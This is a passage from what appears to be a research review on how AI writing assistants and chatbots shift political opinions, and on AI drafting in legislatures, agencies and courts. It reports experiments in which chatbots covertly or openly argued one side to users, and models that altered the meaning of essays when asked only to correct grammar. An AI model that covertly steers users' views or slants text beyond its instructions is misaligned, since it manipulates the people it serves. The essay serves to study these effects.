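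Access to the model was assigned at random, but people chose how much to use it, and those without a firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem, though it would understate the effect of heavy use.

The two findings may still be compatible. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, the model always had the writer's stance, so it could make a strong case for that side. Someone who pastes in only an essay question gives the model no side to argue for, so it is more likely to discuss both. AI drafts may therefore exaggerate an opinion the user states and understate one the user leaves out.

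Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised the essays after receiving an expert's comments, which the models received too. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions, while the models changed it more and mostly in one direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was not ready for self-driving cars because their "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In Claude Haiku's grammar edit, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and America was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The expert's comments may have caused some of these changes, because advice on the argument conflicts with an instruction to fix only grammar.

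*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) came to a more reassuring conclusion about meaning. Across seven datasets, models kept the core content of the texts they polished but made the style more uniform, reducing the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. The disagreement is partly about what counts as content. A post that supports gun control a little more strongly after editing has the same core content, but the change matters if a model makes similar changes to millions of posts.

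### The same arguments for everyone

Even if AI had no political lean, it could narrow debate by giving many people the same few arguments. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), one of several recent papers on this concern, recounts a 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people who wrote argumentative essays with InstructGPT produced more similar texts than people who wrote alone.

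Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared the arguments that people and language models make about political and social questions. They took 195 New York Times debates, in each of which several invited writers had answered the same question, and had five models from different companies answer those questions too. A language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which were substantially the same. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, while others wrote about religious ritual or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

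The newspaper's editors presumably invited writers who would disagree in interesting ways, so nine ordinary citizens would probably repeat one another more often than those writers did. The choice of writers makes the gap look larger than it would be in everyday writing, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when the user already has an opinion, as people who draft with AI usually do. They gave the models a human writer's main argument, tone and a short biography, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. Among essays with the same main argument, 41% of the supporting points were unique when people wrote the essays, compared with about 18% when one model wrote for different people. The models relied on general principles and balanced recommendations, while people more often named a particular case, such as the damage from Hurricane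 Sandy. Users who supply only their conclusion are therefore likely to get many of the same reasons as other users who share it. *CLEAR* (2025) found that when Llama 3.1 rewrote people's arguments, the new versions were shorter and contained fewer premises.

Training on human preferences may be one reason chatbots favour common arguments. Kim and colleagues had two public reward models compare essays that made common arguments with essays that made unique ones. For essays written by people, one reward model favoured the common arguments in 75% of debates and the other in 67%. Training a chatbot with such a reward model would push it towards common arguments. However, these arguments may be better on average, and the study did not measure the quality of the unique ones.

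AI also makes people seem more alike in how strongly they feel. Röttger and colleagues found that readers' impressions of different writers became more alike on 22 of 29 measures. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, studied how a model's polishing affects hostility and rudeness in messages. After Llama 3.1 8B polished a set of online comments, a classifier's toxicity ratings retained only 42% of their original correlation with human ratings. Retraining the classifier on polished text recovered 39% of what was lost. Most of the rest could not be recovered, because the model had turned mild and furious comments into nearly the same text. An official reading AI-polished letters about a planned motorway could still tell who opposed it, but would find it harder to tell who was angry.

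The loss depends heavily on the model. Llama replaced 36% of the words and word pieces in a typical message. Given the same request, Qwen3-14B replaced about 10% and preserved at least 94% of every social signal that Chen and Chen measured, including hostility.

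## Whether ordinary, repeated use moves political views

In the autocomplete experiments, people used a deliberately one-sided assistant for a single sitting. Everyday users draft, often for months, with products that nobody has set up to argue for a policy. No experiment has yet followed such users as they write, so most of the evidence about the effects of default political lean, repetition and duration comes from conversations with chatbots.

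### Eight weeks with a covertly biased chatbot

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search and voice input, running on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The other two groups kept the unmodified chatbot, and in the final survey one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

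The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about taxes or automation. The researchers chose the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits easily into conversations about money and jobs.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0 to 0.07), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues also estimated the share of people who would vote for a basic income of $1,500 a month. The covert chatbot changed that share by 1 percentage point (margin of error about 2.7 points), and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

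Participants saw very little about basic income over the eight weeks. The chatbot mentioned it in 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested financial topics to discuss. Even then, four in ten people never saw one. The average participant had about 2.2 conversations with a mention, and the sentences about basic income typically came to 54 words per conversation. The total was roughly 120 words in eight weeks, compared with 212 in the one open conversation.

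The small dose doesn't fully explain the small effect, though. If the effect depended only on the number of words, 120 words should have moved opinions by about 0.20 standard deviations, six times the actual result. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift more. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention persuades much less than a sustained argument.

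Another reason may be that the effect fades. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, but one would expect this pattern if each mention had a short-lived effect.

Users of the covert chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this would risk losing customers for very little influence.

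The covert chatbot in this experiment could mention its topic only when the conversation gave it an opening, whereas someone who asks for an essay on basic income has already chosen the topic and may get several hundred words about it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that slipping politics into unrelated conversations has little effect, but weaker evidence about people who write on politics with AI every week.

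### Chatbots that nobody told to take a side

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's default political lean moves voters. Before the 2024 US election, 695 registered voters discussed Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden in the conversations. Each voter divided 100 points between the candidates before and after five exchanges with a model.

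Average support for Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 after people talked to a model. It rose from 50 to 54.2 among undecided voters and from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters, and stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters. Another 240 people wrote down their thoughts about the candidates instead of talking to a model. Relative to this group, the three models moved people 1.5 to 2.3 points towards Biden.

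This comparison can't isolate the effect of the chatbot's political lean, because the control group had no chatbot. Talking to any well-informed partner might soften people's views of the other side's candidate. A control group that discussed the same policies with a carefully balanced model would have helped.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports an experiment with 1,523 Americans that included models not instructed to persuade. For each of four topics, including gun control and taxes, the researchers picked the models whose survey answers were the most conservative and the most liberal. Participants chatted with a model for three minutes about a policy proposal, then supported or opposed it. When the models were instructed only to stay on topic, participants were 0.2 percentage points less likely to take the model's side, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Instructing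 the models to argue for a side raised the share of participants who took that side by 10.6 points.

This is the best available test of default lean, and it detected no effect. The study reports its confidence interval as an odds ratio. If that ratio converts to percentage points at the same rate as in the study's other results, the interval runs from about −1.8 to 1.4 points, so an effect of one point is still possible. The test also depended on how the researchers chose the models, because a model that picks the conservative answer in a survey may not argue for it in conversation.

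An older experiment shows that deliberately biased models can influence decisions as well as opinions. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans each played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They then discussed their choices with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 and could revise their budgets. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5.

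About half of the participants given a biased version recognised the bias. They shifted about as much as those who did not, but the groups were too small to reveal a modest difference. In a separate task on little-known policies, the neutral version also moved members of both parties to the left on topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing. A default lean could have caused this, but a plain description of an unfamiliar policy can also persuade people. Fisher and colleagues did not test which explanation was correct.

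### One scale for all the results

Experiments with chatbots that openly try to persuade people give an idea of how much a conversation can influence them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, the models shifted opinion on cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. In the second, models argued against each participant's view of either that policy or a higher minimum wage. The share of people on the model's side rose by 12 percentage points with Grok 4 and by 19 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between.

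Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers. In one of their experiments, it was nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for charity. The advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it when it had to write at human speed and length. A 24-word autocomplete suggestion is too short for much of this kind of persuasion.

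These studies report their results in different units. A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so a half-point shift is an eighth of the range, or about 12 points out of 100. The share of people on one side is a separate measure, and it can change by more than the average does. In the open conversation about basic income, the average moved by about 12 points out of 100 but the share moved by 21 percentage points, presumably because many people were close to the middle and a small shift changed which side they were on. The table lists the two measures separately.

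| Experiment | What people did | Average shift, out of 100 | Change in share on the AI's side, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Wrote an essay with one-sided autocomplete | about 12 | – |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote a post with one-sided autocomplete | – | 10 |
| Velez and colleagues | Had one openly persuasive conversation | 12 | 21 |
| Velez and colleagues | Used a covertly biased chatbot for eight weeks | 1 | 1 |
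| Chen and colleagues | Had one openly persuasive conversation | – | 12 to 19 |
| Potter and colleagues | Discussed candidates with models that had no side to argue | 1.5 to 2.3 | – |
| *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* | Discussed policies with models that had no side to argue | – | −0.2 |

One-sided autocomplete moved people about as far as a chatbot that openly argued with them, which is surprising for a tool that only finishes sentences. The topic may partly explain this, since the 12-point shift was on standardized testing, and views on that may be easier to move than views on presidential candidates. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes US election trials in which a persuasive chatbot moved support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100 in about six minutes.

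Reading alone can shift views this much. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that reading a message about a policy moved people's views by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as its writer. Argyle et al. (2025) found little evidence that conversation with an AI, or a message tailored to the reader, persuades much better than a single generic message. The best evidence that writing adds to the effect of reading is still the 2026 autocomplete experiment, in which the assistant had a larger effect than a list of arguments.

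### How long a shift lasts

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. The best evidence over a longer period comes from a pilot by Velez and colleagues on the same platform. They gave 4,423 people a chatbot for about a week and paid them to discuss social media's effect on mental health. The chatbot either argued that the effect is good or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the effect of about 0.2 from autocomplete on a similar question in 2023.

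Three weeks later, the difference between the groups was 0.10 standard deviations. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for another five weeks, then fell to 0.03 about nine weeks after the chatbots returned to normal. The true difference at that point could easily be zero, but it could also be as high as 0.11. The change in one belief lasted longer than the rest, and eight weeks later people who had used the one-sided chatbot were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

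*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. Conversations meant to strengthen their beliefs did not do so. If drafting works the same way, an assistant that agrees with its user may do little to strengthen their opinions.

No one knows how long the largest shift lasted. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks after the open conversations but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

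The rate of fading determines whether repeated use can add up. Suppose every week of writing on an issue moves a person by *s*, and a fraction *f* of the accumulated shift survives to the next week. The total approaches

$$s + sf + sf^2 + \dots = \frac{s}{1 - f}$$

In the pilot, about 58% of the shift remained after three weeks, which implies that roughly 84% remained from one week to the next (*f* = 0.84). At that rate, the total with weekly use is about six times the effect of one week. For someone who writes about the issue only once every nine weeks, about 16% remains by the next session, and the total is 1.2 times the effect of one session.

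The sixfold figure is probably too high, because people who hear the same arguments repeatedly should learn less from them each time. In the basic income experiment, weekly surveys showed no growth, though few participants saw enough mentions for this to be a fair test. Repetition could also work by building trust. *Tailored to you (2026)* found that people came to see a chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it over successive sessions. However, Velez and colleagues found that the effect did not differ significantly between people who had trusted their chatbot beforehand and people who had not.

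### If influence were proportional to one-sidedness

A rough, illustrative calculation can show what the 2023 autocomplete result might mean for ordinary products. Its main assumption is that influence is proportional to how one-sided the AI's text is, measured as the percentage of text on one side minus the percentage on the other.

The 2023 assistant took the intended side in 86% of its full sentences and the other side in at most 6%, so its one-sidedness was about 80 percentage points. It moved survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations.

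For ordinary models, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* provides a comparable measure. The researchers took political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT, put them to five newer models, and had three other models label each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral. Most answers were neutral, but every model gave more liberal answers than conservative ones. The proportional prediction for a model with one-sidedness *L* is

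$$\text{predicted shift} = 0.2 \times \frac{L}{80}$$

| Assistant | One-sidedness, in points | Predicted shift, in standard deviations | Predicted change in share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 autocomplete (measured) | 80 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23.5 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.0 | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.8 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.5 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
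| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.1 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

On this assumption, ordinary models would have between a tenth and a third of the 2023 assistant's effect. But the estimate depends heavily on the choice of audit. If GPT-5.5's suggestions were as one-sided as its answers in the Washington Post's test, their effect might be no smaller than the 2023 assistant's.

As an assistant becomes less one-sided, its influence may also fall more than proportionally. An assistant that supplies arguments for both sides brings to mind reasons for and against a position, and these could cancel out. If biased scanning causes the attitude shift, as the evidence so far suggests, a slightly uneven mixture of arguments might have almost no effect. The null result for models with no side to argue fits this explanation. Inline suggestions also tend to continue what the writer has already said, which would further weaken the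 model's default lean.

A mild lean might influence opponents more than the calculation predicts, because readers may resist an obvious bias more than a subtle one. In the experiment by Potter and colleagues, Llama 3 favoured Biden most strongly but moved Trump supporters by only 0.8 points, while GPT-4, the least pro-Biden of the three models, moved them by 3.3. Some Trump supporters complained about the models' politics, and a few ended up liking Trump more. Undecided voters shifted roughly in proportion to each model's lean, with the largest shift after talking to Llama 3.

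### Weak effects and large numbers of people

Some commentators conclude that AI's influence on opinion is too weak to matter in practice. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI is extremely persuasive in experiments but that there is no evidence of it persuading people outside them. Simon (2026) argues more mildly in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that an ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. The covert chatbot's tiny effect, the null result for unsteered models and the fading of the social media effect all support these arguments.

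The absence of visible effects is better evidence against propaganda campaigns than against a model's default lean. A campaign has organisers and messages that journalists can trace. If millions of people drifted slightly in one direction because of their writing software, the drift would look like an ordinary change in public opinion. Chat logs would not settle the matter either. *Long-term Measurements (2026)* points out that they are realistic but not designed to show what causes what.

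One reason to take small effects seriously is that drafting differs from chatting. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The covert chatbot often failed at the first step, but that step is not an obstacle when someone asks for a political text.

Writers may also remember more of what they argue. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization (2026)* studied people who argued against their own side while an AI argued for it. It offers as a possible explanation for its results that participants forgot the AI's arguments sooner than the ones they came up with themselves. If so, tests right after a conversation underestimate the effect of writing. This explanation applies less well to people who accept a finished draft without contributing arguments.

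The shifts of many users could also add up, because most audited models lean the same way on most issues. Competing products with similar leans would not offset each other the way rival parties' campaign advertisements partly do. In YouGov's poll, 23% of American adults said they write with AI at least monthly. If all of them wrote about the same ballot proposal and moved by 0.9 to 2.9 points, as in the illustration, support in the whole population would change by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which could decide a very close vote. Far fewer people would actually write about any one proposal. Velez and colleagues quote Anthropic figures showing that only 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

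The evidence so far suggests that ordinary chatbots change their users' opinions very little. The effect of ordinary drafting has not been measured, and an effect as small as the proportional estimate would be hard to detect. An experiment would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.06 standard deviations, and 39,000 in each group for a shift of 0.02. Asking participants about the issue several times beforehand, as Velez and colleagues did, could cut these numbers to about a quarter. With this method, an experiment in which 2,200 people wrote about politics every week, half of them with an ordinary assistant, could detect the larger shift but would probably miss the smaller one.

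## AI drafting in legislatures, agencies and courts

A regulation or a judgment binds people who have never used AI, so political bias in its text can matter even if drafting it with AI changed nobody's opinion. The people who write such texts also differ from the participants in most of the experiments so far. They know more about their subjects, colleagues check their work, and someone else has often chosen the position they argue for. Evidence on their use of AI comes from a survey of judges, software that looks for AI writing, announcements of future programmes, and individual cases reported in the news.

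### AI text in parliamentary documents

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, looked for AI writing in 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish Parliament, all published between 2021 and April 2026. To train their detectors, they took 1,400 older texts from each country, had Google's Gemini summarise them, and had Gemini or GPT-5 mini write a full text from each summary.

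The detector gives a weight to every word and every pair of neighbouring words. If a word appears *a* times in the AI texts and *h* times in the human ones, its weight starts at

$$w = \frac{a - h}{a + h}$$

A word that appears 30 times in AI texts and 10 times in human ones starts with a weight of 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights, and the detector labels a text as AI-generated if the weights of its words plus a constant add up to zero or more. The researchers applied the detector to whole documents and to single paragraphs, and ignored uncertain cases among the paragraphs.

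| Documents that the detector flagged | Earliest period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| UK statements, as a whole | 0.13% (2021) | 2.12% (early 2026) |
| UK statements, at least one paragraph | 2.35% (2021) | 15.45% (early 2026) |
| Swedish motions, as a whole | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.47% (2025–26) |
| Swedish motions, at least one paragraph | 0.99% (2021–22) | 9.43% (2025–26) |

Detections in the earliest periods are false alarms, because ChatGPT did not exist then. After subtracting them, about 13% of recent UK statements and 8% of recent Swedish motions have at least one paragraph that looks AI-written.

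The false-alarm rate may have changed over time, however. The UK paragraph figure rose to 3.51% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. The published rates imply about 770 statements a year, so detections rose from roughly 18 to 27, which could be chance. A change of government in 2024 may also have changed the style of the statements. But the figure nearly doubled between 2025 and early 2026 under the same party, and Swedish motions show a similar trend, so a real increase is very likely.

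The detector could also miss much AI use because it was trained on texts written entirely by AI. It might not detect a chatbot's help when a member asks it only to tidy a few sentences. The researchers searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model" and found no text that disclosed AI use, although the Inter-Parliamentary Union advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents.

Ministers issue UK written statements and civil servants usually draft them, so those figures are evidence about government departments more than about ordinary members. The figures also don't show what the AI contributed. A Swedish motion argues for a proposal that its author has already chosen, and the models that Bruinsma and colleagues tested didn't write mostly against any of the 107 neutrally worded proposals they were given. Any political bias the AI adds to a motion would therefore have to come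 through the reasons and details.

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. Rosário told journalists that the draft also included a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter, which nobody had asked for. According to the Associated Press, he presented the draft to the other 35 councillors without changing it or telling them where it came from, and the council passed it unanimously. The deadline was harmless, but the councillors had unknowingly approved a policy choice that came from ChatGPT.

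### Plans for drafting laws and regulations

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how its version of Gemini could write regulations, according to the news organisation ProPublica. The presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. One employee concluded that the staff's job would be to proofread. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that the department wanted "good enough" rules, that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a complete rule should be ready for White House review within 30 days.

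This was still mostly a plan. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. The sample document from the demonstration seemed to lack the part that would have become law.

An American agency uses a rule's preamble to explain why it chose one option over another, and courts can overturn the rule if the explanation is inadequate. The presenter nonetheless reportedly described most of what goes into a preamble as "word salad". The preamble leaves more room for a political lean than most of the document, because it contains the arguments.

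Outsiders can't easily check whether AI drafting has given regulations a political slant. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, writes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026) that agencies are already using AI to write regulations but don't acknowledge it in specific cases. Someone who wants to challenge a rule because AI wrote it would first have to find out that AI wrote it. Researchers also can't compare AI-drafted rules with others unless they know which are which.

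An agency's own aims may influence its drafts more than a chatbot's default lean does. SweetREX, a proposed government tool, could pick out regulations to eliminate and draft the documents for doing so, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the plans. The tool's purpose is deregulation, whatever the politics of the underlying model. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications for their decisions without improving the decisions. IssueBench supports the point about justifications, since the models it tested usually wrote for or against a policy on request. The default lean matters more when an official has not yet decided what to recommend.

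Agencies also use AI to review public comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies each comment as supportive of, opposed to or neutral on a proposed rule. The legal group Student Defense (2025) sued the Education Department for information about its alleged use of AI to review and answer comments.

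Errors in sorting public comments could slant the document an official later drafts from them. Suppose 500 people support a rule and 500 oppose it, and the software recognises 68% of the supporters and 50% of the opponents and labels the rest neutral. Gemma 4 recognised right- and left-leaning news articles at roughly these rates, respectively. An official would see 340 comments in favour and 250 against, and might write that a clear majority of those who took a side supported the rule.

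The United Arab Emirates has announced the most ambitious programme. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, whose AI system will link laws to court rulings and public services and regularly suggest changes to legislation. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* gives a target of making lawmaking up to 70% faster. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, a more cautious government white paper from January 2026 puts clarity and coherence ahead of speed and has AI draft legislation for human review, within limits that people set.

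Limits on what an AI system is used for may matter more than human review of its drafts. If a system is used to choose which laws need changing, a political lean could affect what the government considers at all, and an official who reviews a draft carefully would not see the problems that the system left out. The UK government has taken a more modest approach with Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants that it announced in January 2025. One tool sorts responses to public consultations, and another was meant to help officials summarise documents and prepare briefings.

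### Lawyers and judges

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of US federal judges in late 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. Of the 502 judges they contacted, 112 replied (LawNext, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 2026). More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used AI weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). A third of respondents allow or encourage the people in their chambers to use AI, while 20% forbid it and nearly 18% discourage it (Law360, *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*).

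With 112 replies, the margin of error on the 60% is about 9 points. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The 60% is about 67 judges, or 13% of everyone in the sample. "Used AI" also covers far more than drafting, so the share of judges who let AI write any part of an opinion could be much smaller.

The evidence on lawyers' use of AI mostly concerns mistakes. In May 2026 three lawyers apologised to a federal judge in California after one of them had used Claude to draft a motion that contained invented quotations. The lawyer blamed "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). Such cases can't show how common AI drafting is, because error-free motions don't make the news. The lawyer missed the invented quotations even though looking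 them up would have exposed them. A slanted summary of the law would be harder to catch, because every sentence in it could be accurate.

### Experiments with judges and officials

No published study has measured whether drafting with AI changes the political opinions of legislators, officials, lawyers or judges. No one seems to have audited the political lean of AI-written bills, regulations or official memos either. Existing experiments with professionals mostly measure speed, quality and accuracy.

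In the largest experiment, described in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges from 118 courts into three groups. The first group received a purpose-built assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. The second received the assistant and general training on law and technology, and the third received only the general training. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that about 60% of the queries were about laws, procedures or legal concepts. Judges with the targeted training asked fewer broad legal questions and used the assistant more for editing and summarising.

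Training of this kind could matter for political influence as well as for accuracy. A model has more influence over which legal principles appear when a judge asks what the law is on evictions than when the judge asks it to shorten a finished paragraph, where the judge has already chosen them. The training could therefore limit the effect of a model's political lean even if it never mentions politics. One way to test this would be to compare the three groups' decisions in politically contested cases.

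*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), a field experiment with public-sector staff, found that AI improved the quality of work by 17% and its speed by 34%. Most participants reported editing the AI's output from their own knowledge, a more encouraging result than in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, where ordinary writers edited only 23% of AI paragraphs. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first is the share of people who reported editing and the second is the share of texts that changed. Someone who corrects an outdated figure also counts as editing, but may leave the document's framing unchanged.

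Researchers know much more about how judges respond to risk scores. These are statistical predictions of whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, accompanied by a recommendation about release. In their review *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that such tools have had modest effects at most. In one laboratory study, people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. In the first randomised trial in a real court, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time but made about as many errors as judges who had not seen one. Judges often overrode the algorithm, and a study in Virginia found that the scores' influence fell over time.

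These results are some evidence that judges don't simply obey a machine. They are weaker evidence that the scores left decisions unchanged, because a judge can change many decisions and still make the same number of errors. A judge given a risk score still has to write the reasons for the decision, whereas a draft opinion already contains reasons, and a judge who rejects it has to write new ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document drafting out of their review.

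Other researchers have tested how models decide cases alone. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT-4o decided a case that real judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Sympathy for the defendant had swayed the judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent more closely, much as law students had. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5 and a different case. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% for the judges, and did not favour the more sympathetic side.

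Both experiments used questions with a correct legal answer, which leaves little room for politics. A model's political lean would matter more where a law uses a word such as "reasonable" and the judge has to decide what it means. Following precedent strictly can also have political effects unrelated to the model's own lean. In a country whose precedents mostly favour landlords, a model that follows them closely would produce drafts that favour landlords, even if it supported tenants in every political questionnaire.

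A study of 200 officials could be enough to measure whether drafting with AI shifts professionals' attitudes. A government could randomly give officials one of two assistants with opposite political leanings for a practice memo, and ask for their private opinions before and some weeks after. With 100 officials in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, the same size as in the 2023 autocomplete experiment. Blind reviewers could also rate the memos, which would show whether the assistants' leanings affected the text even if the officials' opinions stayed the same.

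### A memo on rent regulation

Suppose a city council asks an official whether it should cap rent increases, and the official asks a chatbot for a draft memo. Over five years, the typical monthly rent in this invented city has risen from 1,000 to 1,300 euros, typical wages have risen by 20%, and builders have finished 2,000 of the 3,500 homes that the city planned. The draft could lean either way without containing a false statement:

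| Part of the memo | Leans towards a cap | Leans against a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the problem | Rents have risen faster than wages | The city has built too few homes |
| Options | Freeze rents; cap increases at 3%; cap increases at 5% | Build on city land; pay tenants an allowance; cap increases at 5% |
| Definition of "affordable" | At most 30% of the typical tenant household's income | At most 30% of the typical household's income |
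| Default rule | The cap continues until the council ends it | The cap ends after three years unless the council renews it |
| Burden of proof | A landlord who wants an exemption must show that the cap is unfair | A tenant who objects to an increase must show that it is excessive |

How a problem is stated affects which solutions look relevant. A rent cap directly addresses the problem of rents outpacing wages, but it looks irrelevant, or harmful if it discourages building, when the problem is stated as a shortage of homes.

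Both lists of options include a 5% cap. In the first list it is the mildest choice, and in the second it is the only one that restricts landlords. A councillor who wants to be moderate might support the cap after reading the first list and reject it after reading the second.

The definition can change the central finding. If the typical household in the city earns 4,500 euros a month and the typical tenant household earns 3,600, the same rent takes up

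$$\frac{1{,}300}{3{,}600} \approx 36\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1{,}300}{4{,}500} \approx 29\%$$

of income. The typical flat is unaffordable by the first definition and affordable by the second. Most readers of the memo will see only the conclusion.

The default rule determines what happens when the council can't agree. If its 14 members later split evenly and a tied motion fails, the cap stays under the first rule, because the motion to end it failed, and expires under the second, because the motion to renew it failed.

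The burden of proof works similarly in individual disputes. If a tribunal hears 100 cases and the evidence is unclear in 40, the side that has to prove its case loses all 40. The memo's wording can also put the burden of proof on one side of the debate. "There is no conclusive evidence that caps reduce construction" implies that a cap is acceptable until someone proves that it does harm, while "there is no conclusive evidence that caps help tenants in the long run" implies that a cap is unjustified until someone proves that it helps.

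It is hard to predict which column a chatbot would favour. Most audits find a left lean, which suggests the first column, but a chatbot whose output reflects many economists' doubts about rent control might favour the second. Researchers could find out by requesting the memo several hundred times and counting the choices in each row. They would also need memos by experienced officials for comparison, because human drafters make the same choices and may lean too.

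An ordinary audit would probably miss much of this. A rater who looks for arguments on each side could find a memo balanced even though its definition had already settled the question. An easier remedy is for the official to ask for the alternatives in each row before choosing, but the official has to notice that there is a choice.

### Whether the laboratory results carry over

One-sided autocomplete shifted the opinions of ordinary writers by about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect on professionals, but each reason has limits.

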